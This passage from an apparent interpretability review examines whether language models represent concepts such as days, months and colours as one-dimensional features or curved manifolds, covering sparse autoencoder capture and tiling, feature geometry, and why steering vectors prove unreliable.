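Peng and colleagues dispute that a two-dimensional feature is needed at all. In an SAE for Gemini text embeddings, they found twelve features related to months and reconstructed the geometry of dates from their activations. They ignored the features' directions, so the structure must have come from features being active together. They did the same for colours with eight features. They conclude that curved structure is compatible with one-dimensional features if the features are correlated in the right way.

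*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows how correlations between features could also affect how their directions are arranged. In its synthetic data, each month is a separate on-or-off feature that is more likely to be active when the data are near its part of a circle. The geometry of autoencoders trained on these data reflects the correlations. Linear and ReLU autoencoders produce similar arrangements with two or three dimensions but different ones with eight, because the ReLU lets the network tolerate some interference between features.

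Olah suggests looking for continuity. If a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, a single continuous feature is the more natural description. Engels and colleagues tried something similar on Mistral, and "very early" and "very late" on a given day shifted towards the previous and next day respectively. But one-dimensional features could produce the same shift, because if "very late on Monday" activates both the Monday and Tuesday features, their sum lies between the two.

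Combinations of distant days might be more informative. On a circle, equal amounts of Monday and Thursday sum to a weak signal between Tuesday and Wednesday. If a model can represent "Mondays and Thursdays" without confusing the pair with the days in between, it must use more than a single point in the circle's plane. Separate features whose directions don't all lie in that plane would explain this more easily than a circle.

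### Curved features and what SAEs make of them

Later work has found many other curves. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, plotted activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B while varying one concept at a time, such as age, temperature or colour. The activations formed smooth curves and surfaces, with similar values close together. When the researchers moved activations gradually from one value to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's answer probabilities also changed smoothly. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists further claims, including claims of spirals for numbers in addition problems and for the periodic table.

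Bhalla and colleagues describe these findings with a more general equation:

h = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

Each m is a point on a curve or surface, which Bhalla and colleagues call a manifold, and each f maps that point into activation space. Only a few terms are present for any input. If every manifold is a ray, this is the ordinary linear representation hypothesis. The general version keeps addition and sparsity but does not require features to be one-dimensional. Bhalla and colleagues use it as a working model and do not claim that real networks satisfy it.

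An SAE can represent such a manifold with a small, fixed group of atoms that together span the space containing it, or with many atoms that each respond to one part of it. Bhalla and colleagues call the first capture and the second tiling. They prove that an idealised encoder will capture a manifold in a k-dimensional space if k atoms span that space, the reconstruction error is small, and every pair of atoms has an absolute cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle, k is 2, so the limit is ⅓.

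Bhalla and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic mixtures of known manifolds in 128 dimensions, using SAEs with 512 latents. The SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active latents. With fewer, they split manifolds among unrelated groups of atoms. With more, many redundant atoms responded to each point, which the researchers call dilution. SAEs on real activations also mixed the two approaches in this way, so individual latents rarely showed the shape of a curve. In the synthetic data, analyzing which latents tended to be active together could recover the manifolds.

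SAEs may favour tiling because it lowers the loss. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points around a circle and found that additional latents kept reducing the loss slightly. The geometry explains why. With n evenly spaced atoms of length 1, an exact reconstruction uses the two atoms nearest to each point, and the average L1 cost is

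tan(π/n) ÷ (π/n)

This is 1.27 for four atoms, 1.05 for eight and 1.01 for sixteen. Each doubling saves less, but the savings never stop.

A curved feature could therefore make an SAE miss a linear one, according to the same work. Suppose the circle is active on 1% of inputs and the L1 penalty has a weight of 0.1. Using sixteen atoms for the circle instead of eight would then reduce the loss by more than learning eight new one-dimensional features of weight 1, if each new feature were active on fewer than about five inputs in a million. An SAE could use its latents for days of the week and leave out rare linear features.

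Disagreement between SAEs trained from different seeds is not evidence of curved features, because SAEs disagreed just as readily on synthetic data with no curves. Bhalla and colleagues argue that curved features also explain this disagreement, since many sets of atoms can cover the same curve equally well. Their explanation is plausible for some features.

### The argument from feature geometry

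Language models represent days and months on circles in calendar order, and SAE atoms with related meanings tend to point in similar directions. The usual account of superposition doesn't fully explain this arrangement. In that account, feature directions overlap because the network has more features than dimensions. If that were the only reason, it shouldn't matter which features overlap. Some researchers conclude that even a perfect list of features, with a description of when each is active, would leave the arrangement unexplained.

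Suppose someone rebuilt a layer with the same features active on the same inputs, but gave each feature a random direction. Every activation would still be a sparse sum of feature directions. But if later layers use the similarity between the Monday and Tuesday directions to calculate dates, the rebuilt layer would be less useful to them.

This is evidence against the idea that a dictionary of labelled directions is a complete explanation, but not against the additive equation, which allows the atoms to have any arrangement. Correlations in the data may explain much of the arrangement, as they do for the synthetic months. To show that the arrangement itself matters, researchers would need to change the angles between features while keeping each feature readable, and find that the model's calculations get worse.

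### Unreliable steering

Steering offers less direct evidence. To encourage a behaviour, researchers add a steering vector to a model's activations. This vector is fixed, and is usually a difference of averages like the one for French sentences. If a behaviour has a single direction, the same vector should work on every input. But on particular inputs, steering often has little effect or the opposite of the intended one.

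*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examined the reliability of steering on 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when the examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering vector. Seven ways of wording the training prompts gave vectors with different directions but similar overall performance. Braun concludes that the model's representation of a behaviour is often non-linear, and that steering fails when one direction approximates it poorly.

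The results support the first half of that conclusion more directly than the second. Suppose a dataset about "agreeableness" mixes two linear features, politeness and deference. Half of its pairs differ by (1, 0) and half by (0, 1). The average difference is (½, ½), which has a cosine of only 0.71 with either kind of difference, and adding it will change some answers for the wrong reason. The dataset would look like Braun's unreliable ones, even though the representation is linear. Noisy examples could have the same effect.

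Curved features would also make steering unreliable. If the days lie on a circle of radius 1, the straight line from Wednesday to Thursday stays at least 0.90 from the centre, but the line from Monday to Thursday passes within about 0.22 of it, where the activation barely resembles any day. Bhalla and colleagues similarly argue that steering with a single SAE latent can push an activation off the curve.

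Dividing a dataset's examples into more uniform groups would help distinguish the two explanations. If the dataset mixes several linear features, each group should have a reliable steering vector. If the behaviour lies on a curve, the best vector should depend on where the activation starts, even within a uniform group. Until someone makes this comparison on the behaviours that resist steering, the unreliable results show that one fixed vector is not enough for them. This is evidence against the linear representation hypothesis only if the hypothesis is taken to mean that each named behaviour has its own direction.
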